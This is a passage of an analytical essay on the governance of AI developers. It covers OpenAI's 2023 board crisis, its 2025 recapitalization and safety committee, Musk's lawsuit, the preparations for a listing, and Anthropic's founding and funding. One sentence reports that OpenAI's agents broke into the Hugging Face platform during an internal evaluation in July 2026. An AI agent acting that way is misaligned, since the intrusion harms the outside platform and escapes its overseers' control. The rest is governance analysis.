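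Testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, mostly supports the reason the directors gave at the time. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" (RTÉ). Toner said the decision began partly with Sutskever bringing her his concerns (The Journal, *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*). Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Directors also described him as resisting their oversight (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). Altman answered that there had been misunderstandings and he "was not trying to deceive the board".

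These witnesses were not neutral. Sutskever and Murati have both founded companies that compete with OpenAI, and Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to distrust Altman. But their accounts agree with what the directors announced in 2023, before Sutskever and Murati founded their companies and before Musk sued.

The directors don't appear to have rejected outside investment as such. OpenAI's lawyers played McCauley's recorded deposition to show that the company's leaders had considered massive investment necessary, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

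Safety and candour are also hard to separate, because part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is doing, and they cannot judge the safety of a release they have not heard about. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fried and Reiter cite, the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Toner gave a reason of this kind in December 2023, saying that the goal had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it "more able to achieve its mission". The directors did not announce a halt to any model or product. The immediate cause of the dismissal was probably distrust of Altman, which the directors' responsibility for safety made more serious.

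### What each side could do

| Party | Legal authority | Practical power |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit directors | Replace the chief executive and each other, and put the mission ahead of profit | Little, without staff and computing |
| Microsoft | Rights under its contracts, but no board seat | Hire the staff and squeeze the supply of money and computing |
| Thrive Capital and other investors | A capped share of profits, but no vote on the directors | Refuse to buy employees' shares or fund the next round |
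| Employees | Resign | Leave together, taking their knowledge to a competitor |
| State attorneys general | Investigate or sue the directors over the mission | Little in five days |

Investors had agreed that the Charter came before their returns, so a lawsuit would have been slow and hard to win. But OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers, and Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment seems to have been cloud computing credits, and Semafor reported the day after the dismissal that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the total.

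Microsoft had leverage over the board without cutting off anything, because OpenAI's employees were willing to accept its job offer. The offer made their threat to leave believable by giving them somewhere to go together. If the directors had held out, they would have kept legal control over a company with few people left in it. The researchers they were supposed to oversee would have been working at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Directors who cared only about the mission therefore had a good reason to give in.

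The employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. They had been given few chances to sell their equity, and a tender offer was pending when the board dismissed him. Investors began to pull out of the offer and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The sale went ahead after Altman returned, and in February 2024 employees sold shares to Thrive Capital at a valuation of $80 billion, up 176% from $29 billion the year before. (*Amoral Drift* incorrectly gives the increase as nearly 300%.) Some employees held large stakes. Joshua Achiam, who testified for OpenAI in 2026, confirmed that his equity was worth more than $10 million.

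### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to make more money by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that one sale will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Directors who expect such a bid and want to keep control therefore start polluting before it comes.

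OpenAI had no public shareholders and no takeover bidder in 2023, so *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the pressure to other sources. Its argument has four premises.

1. AI developers cannot afford to pay scarce researchers and computing suppliers entirely in cash, so they pay them partly in equity.
2. Equity changes what these people want. Someone on a salary alone prefers a stable employer, while someone with shares may gain more from a risky plan that could multiply the company's value. AI researchers also have little fear of losing their jobs, because other companies are eager to hire them.
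3. A developer cannot quickly replace its researchers or its supplier of computing, so they can cripple it by leaving. An ordinary shareholder who sells cannot.
4. Nonprofit control and special trusts restrict shareholders' votes and lawsuits, but they cannot stop a researcher from resigning.

If all four hold, directors will give way whenever the mission seriously threatens the value of the equity. The note counts Microsoft as a "superstakeholder" alongside the employees, because it was both an investor and a supplier.

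The events of November 2023 support most of the note's account. The employees and Microsoft prevailed over the directors, even though the directors held all the votes. The premise about motives is harder to establish. Employees may have signed the letter because they trusted Altman, because the directors had explained so little, or because their colleagues were signing. Comparing employees with large and small stakes would help distinguish these motives, but the note has no such data and presents its account as speculation.

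Murati and Sutskever are the most informative cases because both signed the letter and later testified that Altman had misled people. They probably did not sign because they trusted him to be honest. They may have wanted to save the company or their own wealth, which are hard to separate for anyone paid in equity. The employees' threat to leave also makes more sense as a way to protect their equity than as a real plan to go. A mass departure would have made their shares nearly worthless, and they would have needed Microsoft to make up the loss.

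The note goes too far, however, in calling the threat from traditional shareholders "virtually nonexistent". Thrive had no votes, but it campaigned for Altman's return and was also the buyer in the staff share sale, so it could influence whether employees would be paid for their shares.

One remedy the note considers is to pay employees in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a researcher whose shares vest in three years will not worry much about a danger that may take decades to appear. Another remedy is to borrow from lenders who care about the mission, through bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, or through cheap loans that turn into shares if it abandons them. The company could then pay staff and suppliers more in cash. But few lenders would lend as much as an AI developer needs on such terms.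 The note concludes that society should not rely on private arrangements if AI is seriously dangerous.

### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may do too much because nobody can remove them and because a goal like benefiting humanity is too open-ended to reward or measure. They fear "double trouble", in which guardians hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. Their main precedent is Ben & Jerry's.

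The independent directors whom Unilever accepted in 2000 held nine of the board's 11 seats, and Unilever filled the other two. Unilever also appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, but the board could block uses of the brand that damaged its integrity. According to the directors, their objections in 2008 stopped the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, on which the local economy depended.

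The Ben & Jerry's directors meant their July 2021 decision on the Israeli licence to end sales in the Israeli-controlled territories beyond the country's 1967 borders. Israeli law does not let a company sell in one place while refusing to sell in another, so the Israeli partner could not stop selling in the territories without leaving the whole country. In the public announcement, Unilever's chief executive for the brand added a promise that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel by other means. The directors told NBC that this was not their position.

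Unilever kept the promise in June 2022 by transferring the Israeli business and the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic brand names to the partner, who then no longer needed a licence. The directors sued, and in a settlement that December Unilever agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian cooperative and to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. The directors sued again in 2024, partly because Unilever had refused to fund the groups their chair picked.

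In December 2025 Unilever finished separating its ice cream business into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. By early 2026 only the two company appointees were left, and the former directors were challenging the changes in court.

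The dispute certainly hurt Unilever's investors, but it is unclear how much the directors cost them. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a short period. Gioino's Fortune article *Harvard Law* (2026), based partly on an interview with Fried, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But the fall does not measure the harm from the dispute, because Unilever also published disappointing results around the time of the announcement, when rising commodity prices were squeezing its margins. Fried and Reiter also mention the chief executive's later departure, which followed what Reuters called a "GSK debacle", a failed attempt to buy a business from the drug maker GSK.

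### Does the precedent explain OpenAI?

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in November 2023. The directors nearly destroyed the investors' stakes, Altman returned, and most of the directors left. Sutskever and Murati, whom the press considered among the most safety-minded people at OpenAI, later left to found competitors. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if people with money at risk had appointed the directors.

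Two failures out of two are compatible with a fairly low failure rate. If only 22% of such companies ever had a crisis, two chosen at random would both have had one about one time in twenty. Ben & Jerry's guardians worked with Unilever for about 21 years before their public break, and OpenAI's directors had outside investors for less than five before theirs. That is roughly one crisis every 13 company-years. Ordinary boards also have damaging fights with chief executives, and Fried and Reiter do not compare the two rates.

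OpenAI's investors ultimately lost little. A share sale in February 2024 valued the company at almost three times its valuation a year earlier, and by the 2026 trial the valuation had reached $852 billion, according to ABC7 News. Fried and Reiter can fairly reply that the decision was still dangerous, even though OpenAI narrowly escaped collapse. If the chance of collapse was one in ten, the expected loss on a company worth $80 billion was $8 billion. Some investors faced more risk than others. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology and was about to hire its staff, while Thrive could have lost its whole investment.

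It is also uncertain whether the dismissal harmed OpenAI's mission. OpenAI may have become less safe when its cautious researchers left, but Sutskever had distrusted Altman for a year and might have left anyway. If the directors' real aim was a chief executive they could trust to keep them informed, they still failed, because Altman kept his job and they lost their board seats. That failure is easier to establish than a decline in safety. Fried told Gioino that the directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted, but that he was not accusing them of doing the wrong thing.

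Poor execution could explain much of the outcome. The directors gave Microsoft almost no warning, offered the public almost no evidence for their decision, and chose an interim chief executive who tried to bring Altman back. Better-prepared directors might have won the staff over, or at least divided them. This matters for Fried and Reiter's argument because a dismissal that failed through poor handling is weaker evidence against guardians in general than one that was bound to fail.

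In both companies the guardians had formal authority, but others controlled what the business needed to operate. This fits *Amoral Drift* and Fried and Reiter's account equally well. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will try something similar soon, partly because engineers could take an abandoned project to a rival. If they are right, the earlier board's overreach has made later directors more likely to do too little.

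Fried and Reiter favour letting a large majority of stockholders remove the guardians, as Anthropic's stockholders can. At OpenAI in 2023, this power would have given investors a quicker and more orderly way to restore Altman, but it would not have helped the directors hold him to account. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it makes guardians less able to pursue their mission. Sutskever and Murati had seen the conflict from both sides, and neither gave their new companies guardians of this kind.

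## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: investors' conditions, the recapitalization and Musk's lawsuit

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, investors learned that a board they did not elect could endanger their whole stake. They had no vote to change that. But OpenAI needed far more money than they had already supplied, and in its next two large funding rounds, investors reportedly made some of their money conditional on the company adopting a new structure.

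### Money that depended on conversion

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could reportedly reclaim their money if OpenAI did not become a conventional for-profit company within two years. In spring 2025 the Japanese technology group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which would reportedly shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. These terms come from press reports, not the contracts, so they are less certain than the conditions state officials later published.

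These terms made it expensive for OpenAI to keep its existing structure, whereas a protective provision lets investors block a change they dislike. The terms resembled the staged payments that Kaplan and Stromberg found, but SoftBank tied part of its money to OpenAI's legal form instead of its business results.

OpenAI would probably have spent much of the $6.6 billion before the investors could reclaim it. It would have needed new investors to repay them, and the new investors would presumably have asked for the same change.

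Still, investors may not have forced conversion on a reluctant company. OpenAI's managers signed the contracts, and its employees, whose returns were capped, stood to gain from ending the caps. Managers could also use a deadline to argue to regulators that delay would cost billions. But the deadline also gave regulators leverage, since OpenAI risked losing the money if they went to court.

### The fight over nonprofit control

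Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the planned conversion. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

The plan OpenAI published in December 2024 called for a public benefit corporation to run the business and for the nonprofit to become a separate charity for health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder. In January 2025 the press put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's latest valuation, or 9% of the $340 billion at which it was reportedly raising more money.

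Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, led the opposition. Its April 2025 letter, *An Open Letter*, argues from the wording of OpenAI's purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity rather than to build AGI. According to the letter, the nonprofit controlled the company so that OpenAI could use market forces without letting them overwhelm this purpose, and giving up control would therefore breach the directors' duty to the public.

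This argument holds at any price. A charity meant to influence how AGI is built and used cannot easily regain that influence through grants once it has given up control of the developer. By contrast, a charity meant to cure a disease might sensibly trade control of a drug company for $30 billion to spend on grants.

In May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control and that the for-profit arm would become a PBC with the same mission. OpenAI would still remove the caps, which it said had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not when there were many strong AGI companies. Jennings attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Her office has an interest in taking the credit, but the two officials, unlike most of OpenAI's critics, could take the company to court over its charitable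 duties.

Not For Private Gain replied within days that the new plan still did not fully protect the mission. The capped-profit company's operating agreement had put the mission above everything else, whereas directors of a Delaware PBC only have to balance it against stockholders' returns. Even if the nonprofit appointed every director, they could lawfully choose profit over the mission. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to write a stronger duty into the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

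In a letter to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI (2025) said that it was complying with the law and would continue to, and that many of the arguments in a petition against it would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". Five months later it accepted a stronger duty, but only for decisions about safety and security.

### Who controls the company now

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC. The table draws mainly on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

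| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Managed it directly | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints and removes directors, and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission before profit | Always | No, at best balanced against profit | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
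| Right to govern AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | None beyond the powers above |

The Foundation's power comes from a special share class called Class N common stock. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, or weaken the Class N rights. It also needs approval to create other stock that can vote for directors, with some exceptions for existing share classes.

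Stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors could use this power against directors they consider too committed to the mission. That would be hard, because if every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against the removal, the other holders need nine-tenths of the remaining votes. At the time of the recapitalization, they could not have succeeded without Microsoft, because everyone else together held only 47%.

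Even a successful vote would have removed at most two of the PBC's original seven directors in a year, and the Foundation alone would have chosen their successors. Investors cannot remove the Foundation's own directors, so Fried and Reiter still call OpenAI's guardians "fully insulated", unlike Anthropic's.

A more serious weakness is that the same people sit on both boards. At the recapitalization, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also became directors of the PBC. They therefore have the power to dismiss themselves as PBC directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes them as largely deferring to Altman. The news organization CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would protect the Foundation's independence and received no answer (KPBS, 2025).

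OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap should also help directors know more about the company, because they attend the PBC's meetings. In 2023 the independent directors suffered from knowing too little. The attorneys general accepted the overlap with one director serving only the Foundation at first and a second within a year. By September 2026 OpenAI had not named the second. In July it had added two people to both boards, and Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

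### The power to stop a release

The exception at the start was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. He may observe every PBC board meeting and receives the information its directors get. His committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, even by halting a model's release, whether or not the model passes the tests in OpenAI's own safety policy.

The PBC's certificate of incorporation also contains the duty that critics had asked for, but only on safety and security issues. On those issues, directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This goes well beyond ordinary PBC law. If a stockholder sued because the board had delayed a profitable model over a security flaw, the directors could answer that the certificate forbade them to consider the lost profit.

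Outside that field, ordinary balancing applies. The rule does not expressly cover lobbying, prices or the speed of hiring, although all of them can affect the mission. Much therefore depends on who decides what counts as a safety issue. The committee's approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and the PBC, and a September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's authority. OpenAI has published neither document. It is also unclear how far the committee can control the training and internal testing of unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which a power over releases alone could not have prevented.

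Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony weakens an objection by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called nonprofit control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter gave no dates, reasons or model names. The lack of resistance may mean that the committee has strong authority, or that it asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

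Its resources are small. The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff working on oversight of the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description, because the nonprofit can halt the company's products, but Taylor was answering a question about safety researchers and did not deny that the Foundation has oversight duties.

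The attorneys general can enforce the conditions. California's agreement can end only if both parties consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its mission and give 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a sale of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The notice doesn't give the attorneys general a veto, so one who objected would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

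OpenAI also had to keep its Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so the critics doubt that it legally binds the company.

The agreements also bear on press reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation determines its mission, and a tax form only describes it. Even if the reports are accurate, the omission would be evidence of how OpenAI wants to present itself, not of a change in its legal duties. The April 2025 letter quoted the certificate's purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", so that phrase lacked "safely" before the recapitalization. In October 2025 the Delaware Department of Justice summarized the mission as including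 "safe development and distribution", and critics found no public change to the mission in the following year.

### What the nonprofit gained and gave up

The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the company. Microsoft received roughly 27%, or $135 billion, and current and former employees and other investors received the remaining 47%. All of them now hold ordinary stock with no cap on returns.

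Microsoft had invested $13 billion on terms that originally capped its return at about $92 billion, and the stake it received in the exchange was worth more than that on the first day. According to Fortune (2025), it also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verified arrival of AGI, whichever comes first. In return, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

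Whether the nonprofit did well depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The old terms gave the nonprofit almost nothing until investors and employees had reached their combined caps, which total more than $250 billion according to the unofficial court summary. Later investors could have raised that total, and Microsoft's largest cap was due to grow every year, so the table also shows a hypothetical total of $1 trillion. The table leaves out the nonprofit's old 2%, the warrant, and any dilution of the new stake.

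| Total paid to all owners over time | Nonprofit's share under $250 billion of caps | Nonprofit's share under $1 trillion of caps | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new stake is better for the nonprofit if the total is below about 1.35 times the combined caps. That threshold is $338 billion in the second column and $1.35 trillion in the third.

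A small chance of enormous profits can make the old claim worth more than the new stake. Suppose there is a 90% chance that OpenAI pays its owners $200 billion and a 10% chance that it pays them $10 trillion. With caps totaling $1 trillion, the old claim would be worth $900 billion on average and the new stake $307 billion. The nonprofit would have a 90% chance of ending up better off with the new stake, but the exchange would reduce the expected value of its holding by about two-thirds.

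OpenAI can respond that the old claim would have been paid last and might have yielded nothing for decades, while the Foundation can sell ordinary stock and spend the money. If several companies build AGI, competition will also make profits above the caps less likely. Independent financial advisers assisted the Foundation's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Delaware hired its own adviser, Moelis & Company. California's agreement treats the terms as fair to the nonprofit, but it relies on information that OpenAI supplied.

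Not For Private Gain replies that OpenAI has disclosed neither the details of the caps nor the size of the warrant, so outsiders cannot check the exchange. It says the new terms would be acceptable if they matched the expected value of the old claim under the forecasts OpenAI showed investors, but that this is unlikely. The Foundation has so far made little use of the advantage of getting money earlier. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, less than 1% of the value of its stake.

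OpenAI presents the warrant as the replacement for the upside that the nonprofit lost. It lets the Foundation obtain more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires average growth of over 16.6% a year. As a hypothetical example, suppose a share costs $100 today and the warrant covers 100 shares at $1,000 each. If the price after 15 years is $900, the warrant is worth nothing. At $1,200 it is worth $20,000, and at $2,000 it is worth $100,000. OpenAI has not said how many shares the actual warrant covers.

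New shares make the target harder to reach. Without dilution, a tenfold rise in the share price would require the company to be worth $5 trillion. It would now require about $5.9 trillion, judging by the 2026 funding rounds and ignoring shares issued to staff.

The critics fear that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed when the public might need caution. As OpenAI describes it, only the price at the end of the 15 years counts, so a delay of a few months would barely reduce the warrant's value if the company caught up later. The warrant does reward risk, though. In the example, a guaranteed price of $1,000 makes it worthless, while a coin toss between $0 and $2,000 makes it worth $50,000 on average. The old claim to profits above the caps also rewarded risk, so this conflict is not new. But the Foundation's safety committee now has to judge releases for an owner that gains most from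 extreme success.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken their promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and had enriched themselves through the conversion, with Microsoft's support. He said they had misled him into giving $38 million (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*). He dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, according to a Fortune headline that AI Law Wiki lists.

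In his lawsuit, Musk sought tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI. Both accounts of his motives may be true, but neither would settle whether OpenAI had misused charitable money.

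The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk's strongest evidence was OpenAI's own founding promises and signs that the company had changed. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that it had become "a product focused organization", Courthouse News reported. She also described a safety process that she thought OpenAI should have followed even though the model being tested was not dangerous. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that she had never been an executive or a director. Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, and questioned him about the restructuring and the partnership with Microsoft.

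Emails from 2017 weakened Musk's position by showing that he had wanted to control a for-profit OpenAI himself. They make it harder to believe that he objected to profit as such, but they do not prove that the later conversion was lawful, since a donor's bad motives do not release a charity from its duties.

On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Altman had told Musk about the capped-profit company in 2019, five years before the lawsuit, when he sent him a draft of its announcement.

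Because the verdict found that the claims were brought too late, it did not decide whether the founders' promises created a binding charitable duty, whether the Microsoft deals breached it, or whether the nonprofit received a fair price in 2025. The attorneys general can still act. Bonta reserved all his rights in the October 2025 agreement, and his promise not to object assumed that OpenAI had left out no important facts. Few others could bring such a case. OpenAI can therefore carry on without having to defend the conversion to a final judgment.

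### Preparing for the stock market

In February 2026, before the verdict, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion.

On 8 June OpenAI said it had confidentially filed an S-1, the registration statement a company needs before it sells shares to the public. In a confidential filing, the US securities regulator reviews a draft before investors or competitors can read it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), OpenAI announced the filing because it expected a leak, and added that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In April its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said that the attraction of public markets is that they are much larger than private ones, which matters if computing power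 decides who wins. In August she told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026).

The 2025 conditions do not stop OpenAI from going public. The Foundation keeps its powers for as long as it holds the Class N stock, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give that stock up. But as of September 2026, OpenAI had not confirmed that these powers and the safety committee's contract would continue unchanged after a listing. The published S-1 should show whether they will, since buyers need to know who elects the directors.

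Private money has become harder to raise in the meantime. In the autumn OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but it lowered its target to $15 billion to $20 billion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the first $11 billion had arrived by 6 November. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, puts the round at $15 billion, but the technology site The Information later reported that OpenAI still had only $11 billion. If the Foundation has neither bought nor sold shares, its 22% stake would be worth about $275 billion at the new valuation.

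OpenAI needs the money because its losses exceed its sales. In the third quarter it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in stock compensation. It is on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to reporting by The Information cited in NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). At that rate, $15 billion would last four months. Sales had also stopped growing, with annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, roughly 20% below the company's internal target.

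Advertising in ChatGPT is one of the new sources of income. Friar said on 3 December that it had reached an annual rate of $3 billion. But OpenAI extrapolated that from Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shops, and she warned against making too much of the figure, according to UDN's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收*.

On the same day, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, sent employees a memo on becoming a public company. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* quotes it at length from CNBC, which had seen the text. Brockman replaced weekly users, previously OpenAI's main measure of success, with "time-discounted revenue", which counts money for less the later it arrives. At an illustrative rate of 30% a year, $100 expected in two years counts as $59 today. Brockman also wanted most projects to produce results within about six months, according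 to Bloomberg's account of the memo.

He told staff to accept the pressures of running a disciplined business but to "resist those which get in the way of the mission". OpenAI would keep the free version of ChatGPT and use its revenue to fund research that makes AI cheaper for everyone. In the meantime, it would sometimes build new capabilities for paying customers first. This is a reasonable plan for a company that spends two dollars for every dollar it earns, and for many users it may do no harm.

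The memo also illustrates the limit of the mission-only rule. Brockman wrote that greater efficiency would let OpenAI put more computing into "revenue-generating purposes". Safety research needs computing too, and much of it will not produce revenue within six months. The directors can consider stockholders' returns when they divide computing between the two only if they treat the division as an ordinary business decision rather than a safety issue.

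## Anthropic as a private company: an independent trust and conventional investors

Anthropic's founders chose who would guard the company's mission while raising money from conventional investors, whereas OpenAI inherited its guardians from its years as a nonprofit. Seven former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, led by Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. TIME reported in 2024 that Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's Charter. The founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*.

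### Why a company that fears AI builds it

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need to work with the largest models because the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also need large models. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge between them. Researchers also have to test how well each method works as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that convincing evidence of the danger will come only from working on them.

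Frontier models are expensive, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says commercial success greatly helps pay for them. The company also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices, and it thinks they will copy only a company that succeeds technically and commercially. On this view, the growth that investors want is usually good for the mission too.

The main objection is that a new frontier developer speeds up the race. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first funding round, shared this worry, telling Semafor that a safety-focused company was great but that "this is proliferation". Anthropic admits the trade-off in its 2023 essay and warns against safety research that speeds up the release of dangerous technology.

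Anthropic's defenders usually reply that OpenAI and Google would have built these models anyway, so one more developer adds little speed and at least one careful company is at the frontier. This argument was more convincing in 2021 than it is now. A small laboratory may not have changed its rivals' plans, but by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together took more than half of US venture investment. If Anthropic's presence brings dangerous models forward by six months, its safety work has to be worth more than the six months of preparation that everyone else loses, and nobody has measured either.

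Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic says it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety* suggested another possible reason, and both could be true. By the commenter's recollection, the first limited release came about two months after Anthropic's biggest funder went bankrupt and a month before Google invested.

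In spring 2023, Anthropic was seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. In an investor presentation obtained by TechCrunch, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (quoted in AIwire, 2023).

This prediction would strongly appeal to a venture fund that needs one enormous winner. It is more troubling for safety, because a company that believes it has three years to secure a permanent lead has a strong reason to hurry. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic expected the leaders to pull away from newcomers while staying level with each other, though the word "anyone" fits this poorly. The prediction has not come true so far, but the "subsequent cycles" have only just begun. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter counted xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, among the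 companies that were catching up with OpenAI or might have passed it.

### From sympathetic backers to conventional investors

Most of Anthropic's first investors had shown an interest in AI risk before they invested. The backers of the company's $124 million Series A included Tallinn, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (Anthropic, 2021). Tallinn had earlier offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI. He took no board seat at Anthropic.

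Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and donated heavily to work on AI risk, led Anthropic's $580 million Series B in 2022. Anthropic listed two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, among the other investors. FTX paid about $500 million for non-voting shares and collapsed that November.

FTX's bankruptcy managers then had to raise as much as they could for its creditors. They sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and the largest buyer in the first sale was a company owned by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state investment funds. An investor's sympathy for a mission is therefore a weak safeguard, because it does not pass to whoever buys the shares. The creditors missed most of the gain. FTX had owned about 8% of Anthropic, and even if later funding rounds had diluted that by half, the stake would have been worth $15 billion by February 2026.

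Amazon and Google, the next to invest, had put in about $6 billion between them by May 2024, and each owned less than 15% of the company, a person familiar with the matter told TIME. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, said that neither company's shares carried votes. They therefore could not control Anthropic by voting, but they may still have influence because they supply its computing. Microsoft likewise supplied OpenAI's computing and had no vote there in November 2023.

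Venture firms, large asset managers and sovereign funds led most of Anthropic's later rounds. Spark Capital led its May 2023 round, Lightspeed the March 2025 round and ICONIQ the September 2025 round. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund, and the investment firm Coatue led the February 2026 round.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Not announced |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Not announced |
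| May 2023 | $450 million | About $4.1 billion |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
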